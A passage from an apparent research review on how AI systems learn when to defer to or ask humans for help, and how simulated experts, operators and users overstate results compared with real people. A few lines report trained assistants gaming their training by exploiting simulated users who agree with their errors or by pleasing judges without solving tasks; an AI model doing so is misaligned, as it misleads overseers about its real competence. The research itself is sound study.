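| Unfair | 722 | 708 | 687 |

The best method changes with the type of analyst. A researcher who had simulated only sparse analysts would recommend predicting each analyst's errors, while one who had simulated only standard analysts would recommend choosing analysts at random. Alves and colleagues suggest that the sparse, model-agreeing and unfair analysts are easier to model because a single feature dominates their errors or because they use fewer features. If so, simple synthetic experts favour methods that try to learn each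 expert's strengths, and may account for some of those methods' reported success.

Absences also affected the whole-batch method, whose loss rose from 765 to 783 when half the analysts were missing, while random assignment did no worse. In their 2024 paper, Alves and colleagues point out that some methods discourage overuse of an expert by charging a fixed cost per request. A fixed cost can't represent an expert whose availability changes from day to day. They also warn against training the classifier and the deferral rule together. Joint training can neglect the cases that would be deferred, so the classifier does worst on them when the expert is away and it has to decide them itself. Their method takes the day's quotas as an input and reduces the cost of errors by 8.4% on average, but they tested it with nine synthetic analysts, so the size of the reduction with real analysts is unknown.

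Alves and colleagues write that researchers should prefer real human decisions, where available, to FiFAR's simulated ones. They add that their formulas may exaggerate bias, because each feature can push an analyst's errors in only one direction.

### The same method with synthetic and real experts

In *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, Raman and Yee (2021) tested one method on both synthetic and real experts. A system that works with one doctor or driver should learn that person's strengths. So they trained a network on many people's records to predict whether a human would label a photograph correctly, then trained it further on one expert's records. The synthetic experts were of a common kind, perfect on some classes and random on the rest. The real experts were 11 people who had labelled the same kind of photographs.

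The extra training improved the predictions for the synthetic experts, especially those who knew few classes, but did not consistently help for the real annotators. Raman and Yee conclude that the method can pick up simple patterns of skill but "struggles with nuance". When the extra training did improve the predictions for a real annotator, the whole system also became more accurate in 75% of cases, so the weak point seems to be learning what the person is good at.

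The comparison was slightly uneven because each synthetic expert labelled 500 photographs and each real one only 200. Half of each set was used for the extra training, so the network had 250 examples of a synthetic expert's simple pattern but only 100 of a real expert's more complicated one. People presumably make few mistakes on such photographs, so those 100 examples may contain only a handful of errors to learn from. More data might narrow the difference, but a developer who deploys such a system will rarely have thousands of decisions from one person. Raman and Yee also simulated ten drivers who slow down in rain and darkness, and there the extra training shortened trips by 30 seconds on average, so the method would have looked successful if they had tested it only on simulated experts.

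The study by Palomba and colleagues is newer and broader, with seven methods on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. On the synthetic data, the expert's lead over the model reached 42 points when the best system handed over a tenth of the cases. On the real datasets, the largest lead was the 30 points for the tweets, and the lead for the X-rays never exceeded 21. A large lead is expected on the synthetic data because the generator is designed to produce some cases that suit the expert and others that suit the model. The tasks differ as well as the experts, so the numbers do not measure the effect of simulation alone. They do show that a method's benefit on this synthetic dataset is a poor guide to its benefit with people, which was absent or negative for the galaxy pictures.

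Even real recorded labels cannot show how experts respond to a request for help, because the people who gave them were not answering one. Palomba and colleagues cite a study by Bondi and colleagues in which people looked for animals in camera-trap photographs. The combined system performed differently depending on how it told people that it had deferred to them, so an expert's accuracy can depend on how the novice asks.

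### When the expert is a robot operator

A robot that asks for help also has to wait for it. If each second of waiting costs w and the expected delay is d seconds, the rule becomes

e(x) − n(x) > c + w · d

If each second of delay carries a penalty of 0.01, a 30-second delay would cancel the whole benefit of asking the simulated expert from the worked example about a hard case. Delay can also reduce e(x) itself, because the situation may get worse before the operator takes over.

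*Learning When to Ask for Help* (Igbinedion, 2023) used a shortest-path planner as the "human" during training. A robot had to reach a given point in a simulated building, and a small network decided at each step whether to go on alone or ask for help. The planner answered every request with the next step of the best route. In buildings the network had not seen, the robot reached its goal in 52% of runs alone and in 91% with help from the planner, which supplied 30% of the actions.

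A real person then replaced the planner, without the network being retrained. The person steered with a joystick, saw roughly what the robot saw and had no map. In 14 runs through a simulated university basement, the robot succeeded 93% of the time when it had help with 23% of its actions, and 7% of the time without help. The learned rule for asking for help was therefore still useful with a partner who lacked the planner's map and precision.

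This result shows little more than that the method can work. The building changed along with the expert, and the robot alone almost always failed in the new building, so help had much more room to make a difference. Thirteen successes in 14 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 66% to nearly 100%. Igbinedion did not test another rule with the human expert, such as asking equally often but at random, so the benefit of asking at the right moments is unmeasured. The scores also count steps instead of seconds, so a slow operator would look as good as a fast one.

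*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. A robot explores tunnel-like spaces and alerts a remote operator, who can place a waypoint to guide it out of trouble. Alerts usually depend on fixed thresholds, and here the robot raised one when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The paper instead trains a policy on 134 recorded missions to estimate when an operator's help is likely to lead to progress that the robot would not make alone. This is the same rule for asking, applied to explored area instead of right answers.

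Jiang and colleagues' simulated operators were more realistic than a planner. They were fitted to the interventions of 27 people, with separate models for experienced and inexperienced operators, so their waypoints could be unhelpful. But they answered every alert immediately. The researchers ran 100 simulated missions, then had 20 people, most of them inexperienced, supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors while also checking the labels of objects it had detected. The table lists results for the threshold first and the learned policy second.

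| Measure | Simulated experienced operators | Simulated inexperienced operators | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 199 → 232 | 190 → 217 | 596 → 678 |
| Area explored per alert (m²) | 8.3 → 21.1 | 4.7 → 16.7 | 49.8 → 73.1 |
| Recovery time after an alert (seconds) | 70.5 → 29.1 | 100.6 → 41.2 | 14.0 → 11.0 |

The learned policy increased explored area by 14% with people, close to the 17% and 14% gains with the two kinds of simulated operator. The other gains were smaller with people. Recovery time fell by 59% with both kinds of simulated operator but by only 21% with people, a reduction that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The area per alert rose by a factor of 2.5 or 3.6 in simulation and by about 1.5 with people.

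The operators' delays are a poor explanation for the smaller gains, because recovery times with the threshold alerts were five to seven times shorter in the study with people, even though only those times included the operator's reaction time. Something else must have differed a great deal between the two settings. The outdoor site did not copy the simulated maps and may have been easier to escape from. People could also step in before any alert if they saw the robot slow down, whereas the simulated operators acted only when alerted. The study therefore supports the claim that the learned policy beats a threshold with real operators, but it cannot show how much each difference contributed.

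Two claims for the learned policy depend on simulation alone. The first is that it outperforms methods stronger than the threshold. The best of these, which estimates the value of an alert without planning ahead, explored 224 m² with simulated experienced operators, compared with 232 m² for the learned policy and 199 m² for the threshold. Jiang and colleagues did not test this method with people. The second claim is that the policy benefits experienced operators, of whom the outdoor study had few.

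The outdoor study also recorded effects that an operator who always answers cannot show. Only 63% of the learned policy's alerts, and 47% of the threshold's, led to an intervention followed by progress. Average scores on a standard workload questionnaire were 51.5 without alerts, 43.8 with the threshold and 39.5 with the learned policy. Alerts evidently relieved people of some of the watching, and the learned policy did so with fewer alerts per session (10.7, compared with the threshold's 17). Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

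### Trust and fatigue

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) studied a supervisor whose behaviour changes with experience. In a simulated shop, a robot arm collected objects from shelves. For each object, the robot could try alone or ask the supervisor to steer it, and the supervisor could interrupt an attempt. Meanwhile, the supervisor had to keep a cursor on a moving ball.

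Interruptions can change whether the robot should ask for help. A successful attempt earned three points, a failed one lost four, a request for help earned one, and an interrupted attempt earned nothing. The robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts at difficult objects, so an uninterrupted attempt was worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. That is slightly better than asking, so with a simulated supervisor who never interrupts, a robot would learn never to ask. But if the supervisor interrupts more than 20% of attempts at difficult objects, asking is better (leaving aside the ball and any effect on later trials).

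Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a model of the supervisor to data from 11 people. The trust these people reported on an 11-point scale averaged 7.4 after a success, 7.0 after a request for help, 6.6 after a failure and 6.2 after the supervisor had interrupted the robot. In the fitted model a request for help raises trust, so asking can repair some of the damage from a failure. Supervisors were most likely to interrupt work on a difficult object when their trust was low and they were paying little attention to the ball. A policy based on this model asked for help at those moments, while a simpler policy based on average interruption rates for each type of task never asked. Those averages hide differences between moments, much as the simulated expert in the worked example hides differences between cases.

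Five people then worked with both policies. The median score was 65.75 with the trust-based policy and 57 with the one that never asked, and the total number of interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Most participants did better with the trust-based policy. The sample is very small, but this is one of the few cases in which researchers fitted a simulated supervisor to some people and tested the resulting policy on a new group.

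People also interrupted less often in this experiment (a rate of 0.095) than in Mangalindan and Srivastava's earlier study without the ball (0.173). The two researchers think divided attention may explain the difference. If so, a simulated overseer fitted to people with nothing else to do would interrupt too often to represent a busy person.

The effect of fatigue is harder to determine, partly because it makes the value of a request depend on earlier requests. If the expert in the worked example starts with 90% accuracy on hard cases and loses half a percentage point with every request, accuracy falls to 60% after 60 requests, and asking is no longer worthwhile. With a simulated expert whose accuracy is constant, a policy gains nothing by stopping at that point or by saving the early requests for the cases that need them most. FiFAR's quotas limit the number of cases per analyst, but its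 formulas make an analyst as reliable on the last case as on the first.

Dang and colleagues name fatigue as one reason an expert's accuracy may change, and their simulated experts drift between perfect answers and random guesses. Their system keeps learning during use from the result of whichever action it chose. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its average shortfall against the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero. But in the general case, the system needs eight times as many cases to halve the guaranteed limit on this shortfall, which may be too slow to follow a person who tires within a single shift. The drift is also programmed, so it cannot show how quickly people tire. The robot studies cannot show this either, because the operators in Jiang and colleagues' experiment worked in ten-minute sessions and Mangalindan and Srivastava's first experiment lasted an hour in all.

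## How does a policy overfit to a simulated partner?

A policy may score differently with a simulated expert and a real one even if it has trained with neither. Training with the simulated expert can widen the difference, because the policy adapts to everything the simulation does, including things no real expert would do. The result is simulator overfitting, an improvement with one simulated partner that does not carry over to others. The mathematics applies to any partner, including experts and overseers, but most of the experimental evidence is indirect because it comes from simulated users of conversational systems.

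### The partner as part of the environment

Suppose a script plays the operator of a robot fleet. Whenever it takes over a robot, it first backs the robot up by half a metre, a step meant only to free stuck robots. A robot that trains with this script can learn to ask for help whenever it needs to reverse, and may never learn to reverse by itself. If real operators usually steer forward, the robot will ask often and get little useful help.

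Nothing in reinforcement learning prevents this. The algorithm treats everything outside the policy as the environment, and that includes the partner. If the policy chooses action a in state s, the probability that the next state will be s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ê(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here ê(b | s) is the probability that the simulated partner chooses action b, T gives the consequences of the two actions together, and the sum runs over all the partner's possible actions. Training depends only on the left-hand side, so it cannot separate the partner's scripted habits from the fixed rules of the environment.

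The simulated score J(π, ê) is the real score J(π, e) plus the simulation gap G(π). Training maximizes this sum, so it rewards a one-point increase in the gap as much as a one-point increase in real performance.

Conversational systems have the same problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of simulated users who agree with an assistant's errors, which lets the assistant earn reward for approval without solving the task. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares training an agent with the same language model playing the user at two temperatures (temperature controls how much a model's replies vary). At the low temperature, the user's replies hardly varied. The agent's training reward rose faster and stayed higher, but its competence at the tasks declined, so choosing by training reward alone would have selected the worse agent.

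### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Choosing among finished policies can cause the same problem without further training. Suppose two policies would both score 70 with real experts, but the simulated expert's quirks raise one score to 80 and lower the other to 60. The simulation is right on average, but the developer will pick the policy that scores 80 and get ten points less than expected with real experts.

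Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give the general result for robots that train in imperfect physics simulators. If Ĵ(π) is a simulated score that is correct on average, then

E[max Ĵ(π)] ≥ max E[Ĵ(π)]

The expected simulated score of the policy that wins in simulation is at least as high as the true score of the best policy, so the simulation tends to overestimate performance. Muratore and colleagues call the difference the "simulation optimization bias". It follows from Jensen's inequality and exists even when the simulator's errors favour no policy in advance.

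Suppose a developer picks the policy with the highest simulated score out of 100. The policies' real scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between simulated and real scores also has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to the real scores. If both follow a bell curve, the highest simulated score will be about 17.7 points above average. Half of that lead, about 8.9 points, is real, and the other half is inflation. The inflation would be about 5.4 points with 10 candidates and about 11.5 with 1,000.

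The less the candidates really differ, the larger the share of the winner's simulated lead that is inflation. If their real scores had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the winner would lead by 12.8 points in simulation and by about 0.5 in reality. This could easily happen late in a project, when all the remaining candidates are good. Reinforcement learning is also a form of selection, because it tries many small variations of a policy and keeps those that get more reward.

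*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) proposes a correction that ranks robot policies without having to run every policy on the real robot. It combines each policy's simulated score with a test for real-world data that differ from what the policy encountered in simulation. A developer with a simulated expert could try something similar with recordings of real experts at work.

### A bound on the simulation gap

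The gap is limited if the simulated partner behaves almost like the real one. The usual measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the two partners' probabilities for any set of actions. If a real operator turns left at a junction 70% of the time and the simulated one 69%, and both otherwise turn right, the distance is 0.01.

Suppose that the distance is at most ε in every state, that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that an episode has H steps. A bound on the gap follows from running the same policy with both partners side by side:

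1. Both runs start in the same state. As long as they remain together, it is possible to match the partners' random choices so that they differ with probability at most ε per step.
2. By the time of the reward at step t, the partners have had t chances to differ. The probability that the runs have separated is therefore at most tε.
3. The rewards are identical until the runs separate, and afterwards they differ by at most 1. The expected difference at step t is therefore at most tε.
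4. Adding up all the steps gives

|G(π)| ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = ε · H(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.01 and H = 50, the bound is 12.75 out of a possible 50 points. A simulated partner that differs from the real one by only one percentage point at each step could therefore distort the score by about a quarter of its range. In an episode of 5 steps, the bound is 0.15 out of 5, or 3%. At 200 steps, it exceeds the maximum score and so no longer limits the possible distortion.

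In *The Bottleneck Simulator*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) prove a related bound for agents that learn in an approximate model of their environment. The bound also grows with the square of the horizon, but it compares the best values achievable in the model and in reality instead of one policy's scores in each.

These are worst cases, in which one wrong move can forfeit every later reward, as when a robot falls down the stairs. If each mismatch affected at most five rewards, the bound for 50 steps would drop from 12.75 to 2.5. An expert who acts in at most ten of the 50 steps also has fewer chances to differ, so the gap is at most 5 points. A policy that seldom asks for help is therefore less exposed to errors in the simulated expert, although it presumably asks when the stakes are highest.

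The bound also limits the harm from choosing the wrong policy. If every candidate's gap is at most g in either direction, the candidate with the best simulated score is at most 2g worse in reality than the best candidate. With g = 12.75, the loss could still be as large as 25.5 points.

The hardest condition to meet is "in every state". Researchers usually measure a behaviour clone's average error on recordings of people, which can be low even if the clone is badly wrong in a few states. A clone that is perfect in 99% of the recorded states and completely wrong in the other 1% has an average error of 0.01, the same as in the example. But if training leads the policy into one of the bad states at step 10 of every episode, the 41 rewards from then on may all be wrong. The simulated partner has to be accurate in the states that the *trained* policy visits, and nobody knows which those are until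 training ends. A state here includes anything that affects the partner, such as an operator's fatigue.

### Two simulated users for a restaurant guide

A cross-simulator test, like the one in YRC-Bench, can reveal overfitting without real partners by pairing the policy with a different simulated partner from the one it trained with. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, ran this kind of test on a system that recommends restaurants, and then tested some of the policies with people.

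Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies with each of two simulated users. One simulated user followed hand-written rules and kept an agenda of things it still had to say. The other was a neural network trained on 1,609 recorded dialogues between people and a similar system. It wrote its own sentences and could respond differently to the same question. They counted a dialogue as a success if the system met all the user's requirements. The table gives average success rates after shorter and longer training.

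| Trained with | Training dialogues | Success with rule-based user | Success with neural user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 1,000 | 98.4% | 42.3% |
| Rule-based user | 4,000 | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Neural user | 1,000 | 97.3% | 95.4% |
| Neural user | 4,000 | 94.0% | 96.6% |

If tested only with the user they had trained with, the rule-trained policies would have looked slightly better than the others, at 99.5% against 96.6%. With the neural simulated user, they failed more than half the time, and their success rates varied far more. The best of the five succeeded in 71.5% of dialogues with that user, 26 points above the group's average. All five must have been close to perfect with the rule-based user, so testing with that user alone could not have distinguished them.

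Parsing errors may explain some of the collapse. The rule-based user passed its meaning to the system directly, whereas a simple parser had to interpret the neural user's sentences. The policies trained with the rule-based user may therefore have been unprepared for misread sentences as well as for a more varied user.

Longer training also caused overfitting to the neural user. As training increased from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, success with that user rose by 1.2 points but success with the rule-based user fell by 3.3. Kreyssig and colleagues saw the same pattern in all five policies and suggest that the policies had learned to exploit the neural user's shortcomings. Training too long against a simulated partner can evidently cause overfitting even when the partner is fitted to human data.

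For the test with people, they took two policies from each training group, the one that had done best with the rule-based user and the one that had done best with the neural user. Each policy held 250 dialogues with people recruited online:

| Trained with | Selected with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Neural user | Neural user | 91.8% |
| Neural user | Rule-based user | 93.4% |
| Rule-based user | Neural user | 90.0% |
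| Rule-based user | Rule-based user | 88.5% |

The neural-trained policies did better (92.6% against 89.3%), as the cross-simulator test had predicted, but the difference falls just short of conventional significance. In both training groups, the better policy was the one selected with the simulated user it had *not* trained with, which is consistent with the selection effect. But these differences were only 1.6 and 1.5 points, and with 250 dialogues per policy they could easily be chance. The most successful policy had also trained for only 1,000 dialogues, and the other three for 4,000, so its advantage may have come from stopping early.

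The cross-simulator test greatly exaggerated the problem. Policies trained with the rule-based user succeeded 45.5% of the time on average with the neural user, but the two tested with people succeeded about 89% of the time. The test with people was easier in some ways, because every request was achievable and participants judged for themselves whether a dialogue had succeeded. A poor result with a second simulated partner is therefore a reason to investigate, but a bad predictor of the policy's score with people.

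Hou, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *A Corpus-free State2Seq User Simulator for Task-oriented Dialogue*, found a clearer reversal with a system that books cinema tickets. A policy trained with a rule-based simulated user succeeded 81.4% of the time with that user, averaged over the course of training. A policy trained with a more varied learned user scored 80.0% with its own partner. Averaged over several simulated users, the first policy scored 43.8% and the second 55.1%. With people, they scored 57.1% and 77.8%. Unlike the training scores, the cross-simulator average ranked the policies in the same order as the test with people, but that test was small, with two experts and 50 dialogues.

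### One assistant, several simulated users

The simulated users in these older studies could discuss only restaurants or cinema tickets, but a language model can play a user in almost any conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the way such a user is built affects the assistant that trains with it.

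They started with a small language model and trained copies of it to help users in conversations of up to five turns. Two other language models judged each conversation, and their average score was the reward. The copies differed only in their simulated users, which Suh and colleagues made from a single larger model in four ways:

- **Role-playing:** the model received a goal and instructions to act like a person.
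- **Real opening:** the model did the same, but each conversation started with a real person's message.
- **Personas:** the conversations also started with a real message, and the model often received instructions to be, for example, impatient or a careless typist.
- **Fitted:** the researchers trained the model to reproduce the users' messages in about 269,000 real conversations with AI assistants. Its practice conversations also started with a real message.

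In the study with people, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. A win rate of 50% means that participants preferred neither assistant overall.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing-trained over untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
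| Fitted-trained over untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fitted-trained over role-playing-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing user had no detectable benefit for people, although the judges' average score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 out of 100 before training to 88.5 afterwards.

Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with every simulated user. They added a second fitted user, trained on later conversations with other AI assistants. None of the tested assistants had been trained with this user. The table of judges' scores has a column for each assistant and a row for each simulated user in the test.

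| Tested with | Untrained | Role-playing | Real opening | Personas | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fitted | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The fitted-trained assistant came first in every row. It led the assistant trained with the role-playing user by only 0.2 points when both were tested with that user, but by nearly ten points with the two fitted users.

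The table also helps separate overfitting from differences in difficulty. The untrained assistant scored 7.6 points higher with the role-playing user than with the fitted one, because the role-playing user is more cooperative. After training with the role-playing user, this gap grew to 15.6 points, and the extra eight points came from adapting to that user. After training with the fitted user, the gap was 6.2 points.

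But this test also overstated the benefit of training. With the fitted user, the role-playing-trained assistant still scored 12 points more than the untrained one, but people did not notice an improvement. This may be partly because the judges were the same as in training, and an assistant can learn to please a judge as well as a user. The study with people also covered only writing. The cross-simulator test therefore ranked the three assistants that people tried in a plausible order, but it did not reliably estimate how much better each would be.

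Errors accumulated over the conversation, much as the bound would suggest. With the fitted user, the assistant trained with real openings fell further behind the fitted-trained one as conversations got longer. There was no such trend with the more predictable user that the first assistant had trained with. People's preference for the fitted-trained assistant also tended to grow from turn to turn, though the sample for each turn was small.

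Suh and colleagues tested the assistants on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, and had other language models check the answers. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the criteria. Assistants trained with the four simulated users met 53.6%, 56.6%, 57.7% and 61.5%, in the order of the table. The fitted user's advantage over plain role-playing was 12.9 points in creative writing but was not significant in mathematics or programming, where success depends less on the exchange with the user. This suggests that overfitting harms a help-seeking policy most where the result depends heavily on how the expert responds.

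Role-playing users perhaps look worst when compared with using no simulated user at all. An assistant trained without one, to write single replies to recorded conversations, met 61.0% of the WildBench criteria, more than any assistant trained with a role-playing user. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. But the assistant still did better when scored on whole conversations with the second fitted user, at 80.9 against 76.8 for the assistant trained with personas.

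### What varied partners can fix

One remedy is to train with many different partners, so that the policy cannot reliably gain from any single partner's quirks. Muratore and colleagues prove that, on average, the bias they study shrinks or stays the same as the number of randomly drawn simulators increases. They also use an estimate of the remaining overfitting to decide when to stop training. Policies trained this way worked on two real balancing machines without further training.

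The benefit of using many simulated experts depends on their errors being unrelated. In the example of the 100 policies, the winner's score was inflated by 8.9 points. Averaging each policy's score over 25 simulated experts with unrelated quirks would reduce the inflation to about 0.5 points. But if half the variance of the gap came from something all 25 experts shared, the inflation would fall only to about 5.3 points. For example, simulated experts may differ widely in skill but all answer immediately, and a policy that trains with them will be unprepared for a 30-second wait.

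*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in theory by analysing training across many versions of a simulator. If the real environment is among the versions, and the set of versions is finite or varies smoothly, the best policy for the mixture loses only o(H) compared with the best policy for the real environment, where H is the episode length. The average loss per step therefore tends to zero as episodes get longer, roughly because the policy has time to identify which version it is in. Five turns of conversation or a short takeover may not be long enough for this, and the guarantee does not cover a real partner who is unlike all the simulated ones.

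Varying the simulated partner has helped when the variation resembled that among real partners. Higher temperature reduced overfitting in *LOGIGEN*, and Hou and colleagues created their more varied user from dialogue templates, without human recordings. The personas of Suh and colleagues also helped, but the assistant trained with them still scored six points below the one trained with a fitted user when both were tested with the second fitted user. A larger role-playing model made no significant difference, but a larger fitted model did, raising the WildBench result from 61.5% to 64.8%. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person. Written instructions can also add new quirks. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simulated users exaggerated the behaviour described in their instructions.

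Phan and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They fitted a simulated user to human conversations and also trained it to show 13 habits of real users, such as hiding their criteria or shifting their demands. Across eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulated users that were new to them. This is a broad test, but if the nine share faults, their results are not independent confirmations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports that assistants scored best on WildBench when they had practised with a specially trained simulated user instead of a prompted one.

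Fitted partners have the weakness that the bound shows. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that as an assistant changes during training, it may lead their fitted user into situations that the recordings don't cover. They suggest starting simulated conversations at various points in real ones and continuing for only a few turns. This keeps H small, but an assistant that practises only one or two turns ahead may never learn that a clarifying question can help later in the conversation. Another option is to collect new conversations between people and the trained assistant and refit the simulated user to them, but this requires some of the human data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

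Games researchers have gone furthest in varying partners, training agents with whole populations of them. For help-seeking policies, a simpler first step is to keep one simulated expert out of training and use it only for testing. It should be a different kind of expert from those used in training, such as a script with delays if the others are trained networks. But once a developer has used its scores to choose between policies, the selection effect applies to those scores too, and an unbiased test needs another expert.

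## Do simulated teammates predict results with real ones?

Researchers have often tested the same game-playing agents with both simulated and human teammates. Results with teammates are only indirect evidence about simulated experts, but they are still useful because a developer would test simulated experts the same way, by building a simulation from recordings of people, using it to rank several agents, and then checking the ranking with real people.

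Most of the work uses two games. In Overcooked, which is based on a video game, two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen, so the hard part is dividing the work and staying out of each other's way. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to decide which cards to play. The best possible score is 25.

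### A clone in place of the human cook

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Overcooked test to show that agents trained only with other agents do badly with people. A partner's mistake hurts both players when they share the reward, especially if the agent was counting on perfect play, whereas an opponent's mistake in a competitive game helps the agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses a branch worth 8 points because it expects its partner to make the best move, but the partner errs and they get 1 point.

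To test agents without hiring people for every run, Carroll and colleagues built a human proxy:

1. They recorded pairs of people in five kitchens and discarded incomplete games, as well as games with scores below roughly what one person could earn alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen.
2. They split the games for each kitchen at random into two halves and trained a behaviour clone on each half. One clone served as a training partner for agents, and they kept the other, the proxy, for testing.
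3. They trained each clone five times and picked one of each kind by hand. They wanted the proxy to score slightly higher than the training clone, since a clone is usually weaker than the people it copies.
4. They added a rule for clones that got stuck, for example by walking into each other again and again. A clone that had stayed in the same position for three steps took a random action.

Each clone learned from only six to nine games. In three of the five kitchens, most clones scored about as well with a copy of themselves as an average person did with another person, but in the other two they did much worse. The clones also never learned from the weakest pairs of players, because those games were discarded.

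Keeping one clone for testing makes this a cross-simulator test, which cannot reveal quirks that both clones share. Both were made with the same method and hand-designed inputs, using data from the same pool of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone is probably closer to the test clone than to a real person. The test therefore favours agents that trained with a clone.

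Even these two closely related clones differed enough to affect the results. Agents trained with the proxy itself did better than agents trained with the other clone. The mismatch hurt a planning algorithm more, and it got stuck in loops when it planned around the other clone's moves and then played with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues mainly compared agents trained with a clone to two kinds of agent that had never encountered human play. One kind trained by self-play, with copies of itself, and the other trained in a small population of agents. Both scored very well with their own kind and far worse with the proxy, while the clone-trained agents did much better with it. The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent, so about 20 people tried each kind. The clone-trained agents were ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the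 other kinds in the remaining two. Their overall lead over both was statistically significant.

Tests with the proxy correctly ranked the clone-trained agents above the self-play agents, but exaggerated the difference because they underestimated how well the self-play agents would do with people. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people adapt and the proxy cannot. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to the delivery point, even when its partner was standing in the way. People could work this out and move aside. A human operator who keeps taking over from the same robot would presumably learn its habits too, which a simulated expert with fixed behaviour could not do.

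### Using held-out agents to choose what to test on people

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used simulated partners to decide which agents to test with people. Their method, fictitious co-play, needs no human recordings. It trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves a copy of each at the start, middle and end of its training. A final agent then learns to play with all 96 frozen copies, which differ in habits and skill.

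The agents under test played with three sets of partners that none of them had trained with. The first was a human proxy built the same way as the earlier one, but from half of only five games per kitchen. The second was a group of 60 self-play agents of varying skill, and the third was a group of untrained agents that acted more or less at random.

Fictitious co-play did best with all three. Its win with the proxy is more convincing than the clone-trained agents' earlier win, because this time the test favored one of the rivals, which had trained with a clone made from the other half of the same human games.

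Tests with the simulated partners also showed which part of the method mattered. Leaving the half-trained and untrained partners out of training cut deliveries with the proxy from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Adding training partners with different kinds of neural network made little difference (9.9 deliveries, with overlapping error bars). Strouse and colleagues also used the proxy to help choose the number of training partners. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with four partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128. Choosing a version by its proxy score inflates that score somewhat, but the top candidates here were so close that the inflation must be small.

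In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents. As with simulated teammates, fictitious co-play scored highest by a wide margin, the clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent, and leaving out the less skilled training partners greatly lowered scores. The agent from a population that had trained together scored about the same as the clone-trained agent.

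The held-out agents were evidently good enough to find large differences. The study provides less evidence about small ones, because Strouse and colleagues report no human results for the versions with different neural networks. People might have preferred one of those. Any developer who screens policies with a simulated expert risks rejecting one that people would prefer, and can reduce that risk by also testing one or two of the rejected policies with people.

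### What an Overcooked score measures

An agent can fail with a new partner because it misunderstands what the partner is doing, or because the partner has led it into a situation it never met in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second kind of failure with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an even-numbered light comes on for one animal and an odd-numbered light for the other, so Bob could always guess correctly from the number. But agents that train together settle on a few buttons, and Bob never learns what the other lights mean. He then fails with a new Alice who uses other buttons, even though the two didn't need to agree on anything in advance.

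To find out how much of the trouble in Overcooked is of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and paired them with one another, a test called cross-play. They then trained ten more with varied starting positions. At intervals during training, they let all the agents play together, saved every tenth position, and started later training games from these saved positions. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention. The table compares the average cross-play scores. The gap is the difference between an agent's score with itself and its score with the others.

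| Kitchen | Cross-play, usual training | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap, usual training | Gap, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

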